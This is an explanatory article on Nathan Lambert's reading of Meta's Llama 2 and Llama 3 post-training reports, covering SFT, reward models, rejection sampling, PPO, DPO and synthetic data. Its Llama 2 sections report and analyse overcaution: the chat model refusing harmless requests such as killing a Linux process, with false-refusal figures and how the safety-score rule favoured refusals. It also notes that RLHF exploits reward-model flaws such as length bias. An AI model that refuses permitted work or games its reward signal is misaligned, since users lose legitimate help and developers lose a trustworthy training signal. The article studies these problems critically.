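# Nathan Lambert's analysis of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 post-training reports

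## Who Nathan Lambert is and how a base model becomes a chat model

Nathan Lambert is a machine learning researcher who works on post-training, the training done after pretraining to make a language model follow instructions, behave safely and perform specific tasks. He also writes Interconnects, a newsletter on how companies build these models. In 2023 and 2024 he used it to explain how Meta turned Llama 2 and Llama 3, two generations of language models that outsiders could download, into chat assistants. Meta published a long technical report on each generation. Lambert read the reports closely, both for their own sake and as evidence of what the leading AI companies were doing privately.

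Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. If someone types "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?", a base model may well continue with three more laundry questions, since the web is full of lists of questions, while a chat model answers the question. Most of Lambert's analysis of Llama covers the steps that turn a base model into a chat model.

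Lambert trained as an electrical engineer and moved into AI during a doctorate at Berkeley. In May 2022 he joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes open models. After the release of ChatGPT he wrote an explainer on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which improves a model with data on which answers people prefer. The post went viral, and Hugging Face had him form a team to work on RLHF, as he recounts in *Farewell Ai2* in his newsletter, Interconnects. In October 2023 he moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, where he worked on the Olmo models and on Tülu 3, an open attempt to beat Meta's post-training of Llama 3. He had left Ai2 by June 2026. Interconnects listed the announcement of his next venture, Trillium Labs, on 2 October 2026. He is its executive director and calls it his "new post-training non-profit" in *My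 recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026). Interconnects had passed 70,000 subscribers when it published *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026), and he was then preparing to launch a book on RLHF.

His analysis of the two reports runs through five posts:

- Interconnects' *Llama 2*, from 18 July 2023, the day Meta released the model
- Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, from later that week, on the model's refusals and further technical details
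- a post on Llama 3 from April 2024, when the first models were out but the full report was not
- a post on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the family, from July 2024
- Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, from August 2024, which sets Meta's methods beside those of Apple and Nvidia

Lambert saw the Llama 2 paper before the public did. Hugging Face was working with Meta to offer the model on its platform, so his team got early details. He explained this on release day in *Llama 2*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. The early access let him publish a long technical post right away. He admitted the post was a bit rushed, and the next day he removed "open-source" from its title because Meta had not made the model's development and use fully available to everyone.

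He was also trying to do at a startup, with far less money, what Meta had done. This made him a good judge of which details someone would need to reproduce the work, and he complained when Meta left them out. He also had a stake in the outcome, since Hugging Face hoped to earn money by helping businesses use open models. (In June 2026 he disclosed advising agreements with Arcee AI, which builds open-weight models, and with the data company Mercor.) Some of his remarks about OpenAI and Anthropic rest on rumors from friends there, which he usually labels as rumors. These remarks deserve less weight than his quotations from Meta's reports.

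Meta's reports mattered because the companies with the strongest chat models published little about how they trained them. Lambert wrote in July 2023 that research sharing was "at an all-time low". Meta published methods that outsiders had known mostly through rumors about its competitors, and Lambert told Latent Space that Meta's account of RLHF was the most detailed yet.

### The InstructGPT sequence

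The term "post-training" came from OpenAI and first reached a wide public with the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. The practice is older than that. OpenAI had set out the standard sequence in March 2022 in its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers that people wrote.
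2. Training a reward model on people's comparisons between answers.
3. Reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores, with an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO).

Lambert said in a mid-2026 conversation, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, that post-training meant these steps when ChatGPT came out. For years, his rule of thumb for the data was 10,000 good instructions and 100,000 preferences.

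### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT trains a model to imitate example answers. Suppose a person writes: "Blot the stain, rinse it with cold water, then soak the shirt in detergent." For each token of that answer, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave it, considering the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

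loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the written answer, and π is the model's probability. If the model gives "Blot" a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.30 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.69. (All logarithms here are natural.) Pretraining uses the same objective, but the text now consists of prompts with good answers, and trainers usually count only the answer's tokens in the loss.

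This works well for teaching a model to answer at all. But the model never sees a bad answer next to a good one, and someone has to be able to write the good one. Lambert's case for preference data starts from this second problem. He argued in *RLHF 201*, an early 2024 lecture on the Latent Space podcast, that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The hosts gave poetry as an example, since many people who couldn't write a poem can tell whether they like one.

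### Preference data and the reward model

To collect preference data, developers have the current model write two answers to the wine question. One recommends blotting and cold water, and the other tells the user to put the shirt straight in the dryer, where the heat can set the stain. A labeler picks the first and often marks how much better it is.

A reward model turns many such choices into a scoring rule. Engineers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a whole answer y. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers one answer to another at σ(difference between their scores), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into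 the range from 0 to 1. Writing y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the ranking loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose the reward model gives the blotting answer 1.5 and the dryer answer 0.5. The gap is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. With equal scores the loss would be 0.69, and with the scores swapped it would be 1.31. If the blotting answer scored 3 points higher than the dryer answer, the loss would be 0.05. Training therefore adjusts the reward model mostly in response to pairs that it gets wrong or can barely separate.

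The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to the wine question would leave the loss unchanged. A score of 1.5 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

Lambert has doubts about how much such a model captures. The method assumes that preferences can be measured and put on one scale, which economists and philosophers have long disputed. It also pools the choices of many different people. If six labelers in ten prefer a short answer and four prefer a long one, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. These scores show a mild overall preference for brevity but not that two groups wanted different things. Lambert told Latent Space that he found even the name "preference model" a little annoying. He said a robot's model of motion should mirror how the world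 moves, whereas nothing in the design of a preference model reflects what a preference is.

### Rejection sampling

Once there is a reward model, the simplest way to use it is to let the chat model write several answers, keep the one with the highest score and fine-tune on that. Say the model writes four answers about the wine stain:

| Answer | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| Blot, rinse with cold water, soak in detergent | 1.9 |
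| Cover with salt, then wash | 1.1 |
| "Try a stain remover." | 0.4 |
| Put the shirt in the dryer | −0.7 |

The blotting answer goes into the training set as if a person had written it, and the model trains on it with the SFT loss. The other three answers are discarded. Repeating this over thousands of prompts makes the model's ordinary answers more like its best ones. Best-of-N sampling selects an answer in the same way, but gives it to the user and leaves the model unchanged.

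The gain depends on how much the answers differ, so extra samples add almost nothing if the answers are nearly identical. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of sixteen about 1.8, so four times the computing gives less than twice the improvement.

Interconnects recommends starting RLHF with rejection sampling, which is likely simpler and is "a much gentler way to extract information from a reward model". One reason is that the model trains only on text it could already produce. OpenAI had earlier used a version of rejection sampling for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, and had used PPO for InstructGPT.

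### PPO

PPO also starts from answers that the model writes and the reward model scores, but it learns from the poor answers as well as the best. In RLHF, the quantity to maximize is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected score of the model's answers. In the second, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the copy's. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that drift.

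For a single answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the new model is as the old one to write it. Suppose β is 0.1 and the new model is about 148 times as likely to write the blotting answer. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the penalty is 0.5 and the answer's score drops from 1.9 to 1.4. An answer with a higher score, 2.3, but a logarithm of 12 would drop to 1.1, making it the worse choice.

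The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that RLHF exploits everything in the reward model, "for better or worse". If labelers tended to pick longer answers, for instance, the reward model will probably give points for length, and a chat model trained to maximize the score without the penalty will end up writing a page about a wine stain. The penalty slows this down but cannot correct the reward model's mistake.

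PPO pursues this objective in small steps. The model writes a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect at each point in an answer. PPO raises the probabilities of tokens that led to a better result than estimated and lowers the probabilities of those that led to a worse one. A clipping rule removes any benefit from moving a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20 percent, from its value when the model wrote the answer. The updated model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats. This takes a lot of memory and computation, because a typical setup holds the chat model, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value function in memory together and has to keep generating text throughout.

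### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers introduced in 2023, trains the chat model on the preference pairs themselves. There is no reward model in its loss:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since the start of training, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. Training widens the difference between them. The frozen copy π₀ gives the starting probabilities, and β sets how much a given change in probability counts. The loss then applies the same negative log sigmoid as the reward model's loss.

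The resemblance comes from the PPO objective. For any reward function, the model that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty has π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss, in which the chat model's own probabilities replace the scores.

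Before training, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log probability of the blotting answer by 4 and lowers that of the dryer answer by 6. With β at 0.1, the expression inside the sigmoid is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the loss is again 0.31. The loss would also be 0.31 if the log probability of the blotting answer had fallen by 2 and that of the dryer answer by 12. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making both answers less likely, which is one reason to check what a model writes after training.

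The notes to Latent Space's lecture describe DPO as the "GPU Poor" version of RLHF, though not technically RLHF, since it involves no reinforcement learning. In his August 2024 post, Lambert uses the term "RLHF" more loosely and counts DPO as one way of doing it.

DPO costs less because it learns from a fixed set of pairs, but this also means the model gets no feedback on the new answers it would give as it changes. Preference data goes out of date with any method, because people judged one model's answers at one time. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that his team at Hugging Face, on a small paid contract, tried to transfer such data from one model to another and failed. Laboratories that can afford it therefore work in rounds. They collect comparisons of the latest model's answers, train the next version on them, and repeat. Once the model no longer recommends the dryer, it can learn little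 from old pairs about dryers, and the labelers must choose between two decent answers.

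## July 2023: Llama 2's two reward models, rejection sampling and refusals

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, the chat version of Llama 2, in rounds of this kind. It began with SFT and stopped collecting written answers at 27,540 because, according to its report, *Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* (Touvron, Martin, Stone and colleagues, 2023), the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with human-written ones in a check of 180 examples. Meta then moved its annotation effort to preference data. Lambert noted in Interconnects that 27,540 was close to what Anthropic had reported and what OpenAI was rumored to use, and he called the similarity a win for reproducibility.

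### The comparisons

Meta's annotators wrote each prompt, chose between two answers, and marked the chosen one as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". To vary the pairs, Meta sampled the two answers from different versions of the model at different temperatures (a setting for how random the output is).

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way, in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 to 249,356. For scale, Anthropic's two public preference datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness, held 166,353 in total. The weekly schedule let annotators judge recent models, and Lambert thought this control over the data would be very hard for others to reproduce. Touvron and colleagues found that the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose sharply as the model improved.

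Meta gathered helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different guidelines. For safety, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke a bad answer and picked the safest response. In 18% of the safety pairs only the chosen answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta believed people would prefer safer answers, so it left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, however useless the safe one was.

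### Two reward models

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. Touvron and colleagues give the example of an answer explaining how Ponzi schemes work, which their helpfulness model scored at 0.98 and their safety model at 0.21. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run got 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. (These scores have been through the sigmoid function, so they lie between 0 and 1.) A single reward model would have to combine both judgments into one number and also distinguish hostile prompts from innocent ones.

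Lambert singled out the use of two reward models as one of the report's two most important details on reward modeling. Anthropic had already described the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness, and he read Meta's design as a way around it. In a follow-up Interconnects post, he called the design "an awesome technological innovation", though he thought the way Meta used the two scores needed work.

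The two reward models' training data overlapped. The helpfulness model was also trained on some safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model's mix was 90% safety data, from Meta and Anthropic, and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data especially helped it rank pairs where both answers were safe. Lambert's notes seem to misread the 90/10 split as 90% Meta data and 10% Anthropic data.

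Meta also changed the ranking loss. The standard version treats a narrow preference and a strong one alike, so Meta subtracted a margin, m, from the gap between the scores:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m)

Meta tried a set of small margins, from 1 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better", and a set of large ones, from 3 to 0. In the wine stain example, if the blotting answer scores 1.5 and the dryer answer 0.5, the loss without a margin is 0.31. If the annotator marked the blotting answer "significantly better", the small margin cancels the gap of 1 and raises the loss to 0.69, while the large margin raises it to 2.13. The higher loss makes training push the two scores further apart.

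The margin improved accuracy only slightly. On "significantly better" pairs, the helpfulness model's accuracy rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.4% with the small one and 80.7% with the large one. Its average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. The margin also pushed scores toward the extremes, which Touvron and colleagues flagged as a possible problem for PPO. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3.

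Lambert thought the margin made sense as long as the labels weren't too noisy, and said that Meta used a consensus of three votes per pair. The Llama 2 report describes three annotators per item for its evaluations, not for the comparisons that trained the reward models.

Accuracy here means how often a model gives the higher score to the answer that the annotator chose. Guessing would get 50%.

| Judge | Helpfulness test set | Safety test set |
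|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety reward model | 56.2% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.1% |

Each of Meta's reward models did best on its own test set. Accuracy was much higher on "significantly better" pairs, at 80.7% for the helpfulness model and 94.3% for the safety model. Meta argued that these clear cases matter most for improving the chat model. GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because Meta only asked it to choose the better answer, while the reward models had trained on labels from the same annotation program as the test sets.

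The helpfulness model came within 1.7 points of the safety model on the safety test set, while the safety model was barely better than guessing on close helpfulness pairs. Average accuracy is therefore a weak argument for a separate safety model. A better one is its accuracy on the clearest cases, which was 94.3% against the helpfulness model's 89.9%. Adding a loss term that trained the safety model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones also raised the share of unsafe answers it caught from 73.0% to 90.4%, at a cutoff of 0.5.

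### Combining the scores

PPO needs one reward for each answer, so Meta needed a rule for choosing between the two scores:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as risky, or the safety score was below 0.15, use the safety score.
- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

At the 0.15 cutoff, the safety model flagged 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test set, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

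This rule can favor a refusal. In an invented example, a user asks how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program, and nobody has tagged the prompt as risky.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right command | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Refuses | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The word "kill" pulls the useful answer's safety score below 0.15, so its helpfulness score no longer counts. The refusal is safe enough to be scored on helpfulness, and its score is poor but still higher than the useful answer's reward. If the useful answer's safety score had been 0.16, its reward would have been 0.90.

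Real scores from Meta's appendix follow the same pattern. Someone taking part in a comedy roast asks for "hilariously spicy" jokes. One model's answer, a joke about the target's mother, scored 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety. Another model's flat refusal scored 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.93 for safety. If the prompt is untagged, the rule gives the joke a reward of 0.05 and the refusal 0.38. A third model told a milder joke and warned against using it to hurt anyone. Its safety score was 0.18, just above the cutoff, so its reward would be its helpfulness score of 0.66.

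Touvron and colleagues give the rule only for PPO. For rejection sampling, they say they scored answers with the best reward model available at the time, but they don't explain how they weighed helpfulness against safety. The examples therefore show one way refusals could have scored highest, but not how often they did.

Lambert described the rule correctly but misread the next step. Meta reversed the sigmoid, which turns 0.12 into −1.99 and 0.20 into −1.39, and then "whitened" the results for stability and to balance the reward against the KL penalty. Whitening normally means shifting and scaling a batch of numbers to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Lambert wrote that Meta was "creating a different linear layer" to help gradients pass through the reward model. Meta's equations have no such layer, and PPO sends no gradients through the reward model because it treats the reward as a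 plain number.

He also wrote that Meta used an "SFT constraint term" from InstructGPT, which compares the model's output with annotators' text. But Meta's objective has only the reward and the KL penalty, which measures drift from the starting model, not from human-written answers.

### Five versions

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions, V1 to V5. It used only rejection sampling through V4, then ran PPO on top of the model that rejection sampling had produced. Lambert described this order correctly in 2023. A slide in Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026) shows rejection sampling followed by PPO in every round, which is less precise than what Meta reported.

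Lambert complained that the report gave no loss function for rejection sampling and inferred that Meta was using the ordinary SFT loss. The report describes the training as similar to SFT, which supports his inference. For an RLHF-trained model sampling between 10 and 100 answers, the best sampling temperature was 1.2 to 1.3, and Meta had to adjust it as the model changed.

Meta used rejection sampling only on its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. It trained the smaller models on the answers selected from the largest one, a form of distillation, but left studying the effects to future work. Lambert guessed that OpenAI had probably trained ChatGPT in a similar way.

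In the early rounds, up to V3, Meta trained each version only on samples from the version before. As a side effect, V3 was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Meta says it fixed the problem by adding the best samples from all earlier versions, but it published no figures. Touvron and colleagues describe the problem as forgetting, where a model loses an old skill while training on new data. Lambert called it overfitting to the reward model. The fix fits forgetting better, because reward models had also picked the older samples.

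PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations, or roughly 18 to 37 hours for the 70B model at about 330 seconds per iteration. Unlike rejection sampling, PPO keeps drawing answers from the model as it is updated, but Meta thought this difference mattered less in practice because it repeated rejection sampling with newer models. Lambert saw only a slight advantage for PPO in the results.

### Level with ChatGPT?

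Lambert wrote on release day that Llama 2 was the first open model he was convinced had reached ChatGPT's level, "except in coding". Meta's main evidence was a human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each pair of answers. The 70B model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. The version of ChatGPT tested was GPT-3.5 from March 2023, not the stronger GPT-4.

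The result only loosely supports calling the two models "level" in ordinary conversation. Agreement between raters on this matchup was at the low end of Meta's range. Meta had also given ChatGPT the system prompt it wrote for Llama 2, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message. When Meta removed that prompt from ChatGPT, Llama 2's win rate rose to 44%.

Touvron and colleagues also acknowledge that the prompts included no coding or reasoning, although their appendix lists a percentage problem about jelly beans among the examples. Lambert pointed out the gaps in the prompt set too, and he was right to make an exception for coding. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the 70B base model scored 29.9, well below GPT-3.5's 48.1.

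He also wrote that the chat models passed ChatGPT after V3. That came from a chart of results judged by Meta's own reward models, which Meta warned might favor its model. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2's lead was smaller, though the final version still won more than 60% of the time.

For safety, raters scored answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts from 1 to 5. Meta's main measure was the safety violation rate, the share of answers rated 1 or 2. A safe but unhelpful answer got a 3, so refusing too much could not hurt a model's result. Falcon, a rival open model, had a violation rate of 3.88%, partly because its answers were short. The 34B version of Llama 2-Chat had a rate of 4.45%. Lambert assumed Meta held the 34B model back because of poor safety, but Meta said it had lacked the time to test the model with simulated attacks.

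### "Too much RLHF"

Within days of the release, users were sharing Llama 2-Chat's refusals of harmless requests, such as explaining how to make spicy mayo or how to kill a process. Lambert called this "very annoying to use" and, in a follow-up titled in part "too much RLHF", blamed excessive optimization. He argued that reward models matched human preferences only 65% to 75% of the time, so a chat model trained against one for too long will overdo whatever the reward model scores highly. His own team partly addressed this by running other tests after each pass of reinforcement learning instead of relying on the rising reward.

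As evidence of the refusals, Lambert cited Meta's appendix, writing that "the model" refused up to 27% of borderline requests. The number is correct, but it comes from an experimental variant, not the released model. Meta trained six variants on about 900,000 helpfulness examples each, plus between 0% and 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. It then tested them on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of candy. The false refusal rate rose with the amount of safety data, from 15% to 27%.

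On Meta's ordinary helpfulness prompts, the highest refusal rate was 0.05%, or eight refusals. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called that figure "clearly very false" and pointed to problems users had quickly found. The figure may well be accurate for Meta's test prompts, few of which probably looked dangerous, but it is a poor guide to how often people would meet refusals in daily use.

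The experiment also gives only weak support to Lambert's explanation. Meta varied the amount of safety data, not the number of reinforcement learning steps, and trained all six variants from the base model for two epochs with its SFT procedure. The results show that more safety data led to more false refusals, but not whether longer optimization would have done the same.

Lambert pointed to a second weakness, which was that the two reward models strongly disagreed on some answers. Meta's plots show safe answers with low helpfulness scores and unsafe answers with high ones, and any rule for combining the scores has to favor either safety or helpfulness in those cases. The roast jokes show what can happen when the rule favors safety.

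Later in 2023 he broadened this diagnosis in *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023), which borrows the term "objective mismatch" from robotics-style reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of how the world moves to plan with. A model that predicts motion accurately on average may still be bad for the task. Likewise in RLHF, a reward model that predicts annotators' choices well may be a poor training target, and a higher reward may not mean better results on other tests. Developers nonetheless tend to treat a rising reward as improvement, even though their evaluations cover only part of what users will ask.

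The paper uses Llama 2's Linux refusal as a prominent example. It is a position paper and has no experiment showing that mismatch caused the refusal. Its proposals are mostly for research: better tests of reward models, better preference data, and combining several reward models so that one model's quirks have less effect.

Meta's results fit part of this argument. Meta had looked for mismatch by scoring its models with a separate reward model, trained on public data, and had seen no divergence. In the safety-data experiment, the average helpfulness score stayed flat while refusals of borderline prompts increased. A developer watching only that average would have missed the problem. Meta, however, measured and published the false refusals and conceded that its safety tuning sometimes went too far, so the released model's caution was at least partly a choice.

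Lambert also wondered in July 2023 whether prompting was causing the evasive answers. In its default system prompt, Meta told the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". Meta later recommended dropping that default to reduce false refusals.

Lambert has since moved much of the blame away from RLHF. In his book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he argues that attributing the refusals to the training method is inaccurate. He writes that developers set the balance between safety and other goals through their guidelines for choosing data, and that system prompts also contributed. He adds that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused a similar request, about killing Python processes, later in 2023. He says the usual fix is to change the training data.

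In mid-2026, Lambert went a little further, saying in *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course that the refusals "largely reflect an overly cautious period of development", when safety was one of the things developers could steer with RLHF. He notes that researchers can now measure the problem directly with benchmarks such as XSTest, a test suite for exaggerated safety behavior, and that the story "faded very fast". This account fits the Llama 2 evidence better than his first one, since Meta's experiment linked refusals to safety data and Meta changed the default prompt. He has not entirely dropped the older idea, since the preceding slide in the lecture still lists over-refusal among the signs of an over-optimized model.

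## April to August 2024: Llama 3's move to DPO and synthetic data

When Meta (2024) released the first two Llama 3 models on 18 April, it described their post-training in two paragraphs of a blog post. It listed SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO without giving their order, and promised a research paper later. Meta credited PPO and DPO with large gains in reasoning and coding. According to Meta, a model that has difficulty with a question will sometimes produce the right reasoning but can't select it, and preference training teaches it to do so.

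Lambert called this a "wild alignment workflow" in Interconnects' *Llama 3*. He expected the order to be SFT, rejection sampling, DPO and then PPO, with each step giving the model a little more room to explore. But he added that Meta had been in a rush, so each model might have had only DPO or only PPO after rejection sampling. He also guessed that Meta had run DPO on its own models' answers rather than on answers from people or GPT-4, which would set Llama 3 apart from other open models.

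The full report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), came out on 23 July with Llama 3.1 and its new 405-billion-parameter model. The final recipe has no PPO, and it uses rejection sampling to supply the answers that SFT trains on, not as a stage after SFT. Lambert's order was therefore wrong for Llama 3.1. It may have been right for the April models, since the report covers only Llama 3.1 and Meta had said in April that PPO helped. Meta did not explain the difference in either document.

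Lambert's guess about DPO was mostly right. Meta's own models generated the answers used for DPO, and people chose between them. But the answers came mainly from the best models of earlier rounds rather than from the model being trained.

### One round of training

Meta went through these steps six times:

1. Annotators talk with several recent models. At each turn they compare answers from two different models and mark how strongly they prefer one. They can then improve the winner, either by editing it or by telling the model what to fix.
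2. Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, starting from the pretrained model.
3. For each of the annotators' prompts, a recent chat model writes 10 to 30 answers, and Meta keeps the one with the highest reward score.
4. Meta fine-tunes the pretrained model on these answers, along with synthetic data for particular skills and a little human-curated data.
5. Meta trains the result with DPO, mostly on the newest batches of comparisons.
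6. Meta averages the weights of models from experiments with different data or settings. It does this for reward models and SFT models as well as for DPO models.

The edits in step 1 help when both answers in a comparison are bad. If one answer to the wine question recommends the dryer and the other recommends bleach, choosing between them teaches the model little. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, told Latent Space that annotators corrected the better answer in such cases, which helps a model that is stuck giving bad answers. The reward model then learns from three ranked answers: edited, chosen and rejected.

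In step 4, SFT starts again from the pretrained model, so each round passes on better data rather than a partly trained chat model. Lambert recognized the value of this in August, writing in Interconnects that a slightly better model lets a developer almost "start over" and reach a better result. He was less accurate about the sequence, writing that multiple SFT rounds come before the preference rounds, when Meta ran SFT in each of the six rounds.

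The first round of post-training needed a chat model, but Llama 3 did not have one yet. For Llama 2, Meta had paid people to write answers. Scialom said that new human answers would have been worse than Llama 2's, so Meta had Llama 2 answer the prompts instead. In *Lecture 7* of his later course, Lambert says synthetic data worked in post-training only once models reached GPT-4's level, and that Llama 2 was not reliable enough. Scialom's account is a counterexample, at least for the first round.

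Step 3 also differs from Lambert's April description of rejection sampling, which was to rank all the answers and train on the top few percent. Meta took the best answer to each prompt, which keeps hard prompts in the data even when all their answers score badly. If the scores follow a bell curve, going from 10 samples per prompt to 30 raises the average best score from about 1.5 to 2.0 standard deviations above the mean.

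Meta then filtered or rebalanced the data, because early batches had too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies. It also graded examples in two ways, counting those with reward scores in the top quarter as high quality and using a Llama 3 model for a separate rating. The two methods often disagreed. Meta kept an example if either method rated it highly, because combining them found the most good examples in its internal test.

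### Why DPO, and what Meta changed

Meta tried PPO and similar algorithms but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks like IFEval. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Meta published no scores from the comparison, so outsiders can't tell how big the gap was or how much effort went into the PPO runs.

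A rough calculation supports the compute argument. At 16 bits per parameter, one copy of the 405B model takes 810 gigabytes, so PPO's four networks would need over 3 terabytes for their weights alone if all were that size. Ross Taylor, who had led Meta's reasoning team, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that companies usually pick DPO for practical reasons like this rather than because it is fundamentally better. Lambert guessed that Meta had saved more memory by computing the frozen copy's probabilities once and storing them, which DPO allows because the answers it trains on are fixed in advance.

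In August, Lambert quoted a member of the Llama 3 team as confirming that simplicity drove the choice. The team member praised the simple loop, which let people work on coding and math separately and feed their data into the same process. Lambert's reading omits the other reason, given in both the quotation and Meta's report, that the loop produced the best empirical results.

Meta set β, which controls how much a change in probability counts, to 0.1 without giving a reason. It did explain two changes it made to the standard DPO loss.

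Meta left formatting tokens, which mark who is speaking and where a message ends, out of the DPO loss. Both the chosen and rejected answers contain these tokens, so including them would train the model to make the same token more likely in one answer and less likely in the other. Meta saw models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly, and suspected this conflict was the cause.

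Meta also added an SFT-style term for the chosen answer:

loss = DPO loss − 0.2 · log π(y⁺ | x)

In the wine stain example, the DPO loss was the same whether the log probability of the blotting answer rose by 4 or fell by 2, given a matching drop for the dryer answer. If the new term adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens, the loss is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 higher for the second outcome than for the first. Meta wanted the term to stop chosen answers from becoming less likely and to preserve their formatting.

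### One reward model, and a measure of refusals

Llama 3 kept little of the reward modeling that Lambert had admired in Llama 2. Meta dropped the margin from the ranking loss because it helped less as the data grew. Meta also discarded pairs whose answers were similar in quality and trained only on those marked "better" or "significantly better", which left fewer grades of preference for a margin to reflect.

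*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes one reward model "covering different capabilities", whereas Llama 2 had separate models for helpfulness and safety. Meta also trained reward models to check math solutions. The paper doesn't explain the merger, but the switch to DPO removed one reason for the old design. Llama 2 used a rule to choose between the two models' scores because PPO needed a single reward, and DPO uses no reward in its loss.

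Meta now taught safety mainly through the choice of examples. For SFT it mixed ordinary helpful answers, safe answers to adversarial prompts, and helpful answers to "borderline" prompts that only resemble harmful ones. One borderline prompt was about how to "steal the spotlight" from a best friend. Meta also put adversarial and borderline examples into the DPO data. Pairs of answers worked particularly well there when their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent meaning, had little in common. Smaller models needed a larger share of safety data. Meta found that data quality mattered more than quantity, and it wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals.

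The Llama 3 report tracked both the violation rate on adversarial prompts and the false refusal rate on borderline ones. This fixed a gap in Llama 2's main safety evaluation, which did not penalize a model for refusing too much. The new tests had over 4,000 prompts for each language or capability, adversarial and borderline combined, while Llama 2's borderline set had 210. In April, Lambert had asked for someone to evaluate Llama 3's refusals thoroughly, "given the history here".

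Meta's safety results are hard to check because the prompts are internal and the competitors are unnamed. Without filters, the 405B model broke the safety rules much less often than a rival open model but refused more harmless requests. Adding Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens prompts and answers, cut violations in English by 86% and roughly doubled false refusals. Meta had said in April that false refusals were down substantially from Llama 2, but gave no figures. The July report shows that Meta was deliberately managing the tradeoff between violations and false refusals, which is weaker evidence for the April claim than a direct comparison with Llama 2 would have been.

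### Synthetic code

Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) says the "vast majority" of SFT examples were synthetic. The report goes into most detail on code, for which Meta generated over 2.7 million examples. About a million came from a process that ran the code:

1. Meta shows the model a random snippet of code and asks for a programming problem inspired by it. The snippets keep the problems varied.
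2. The model solves the problem in a given language. Meta found that it helped to include general rules of good programming in the prompt and to have the model explain its thinking in comments.
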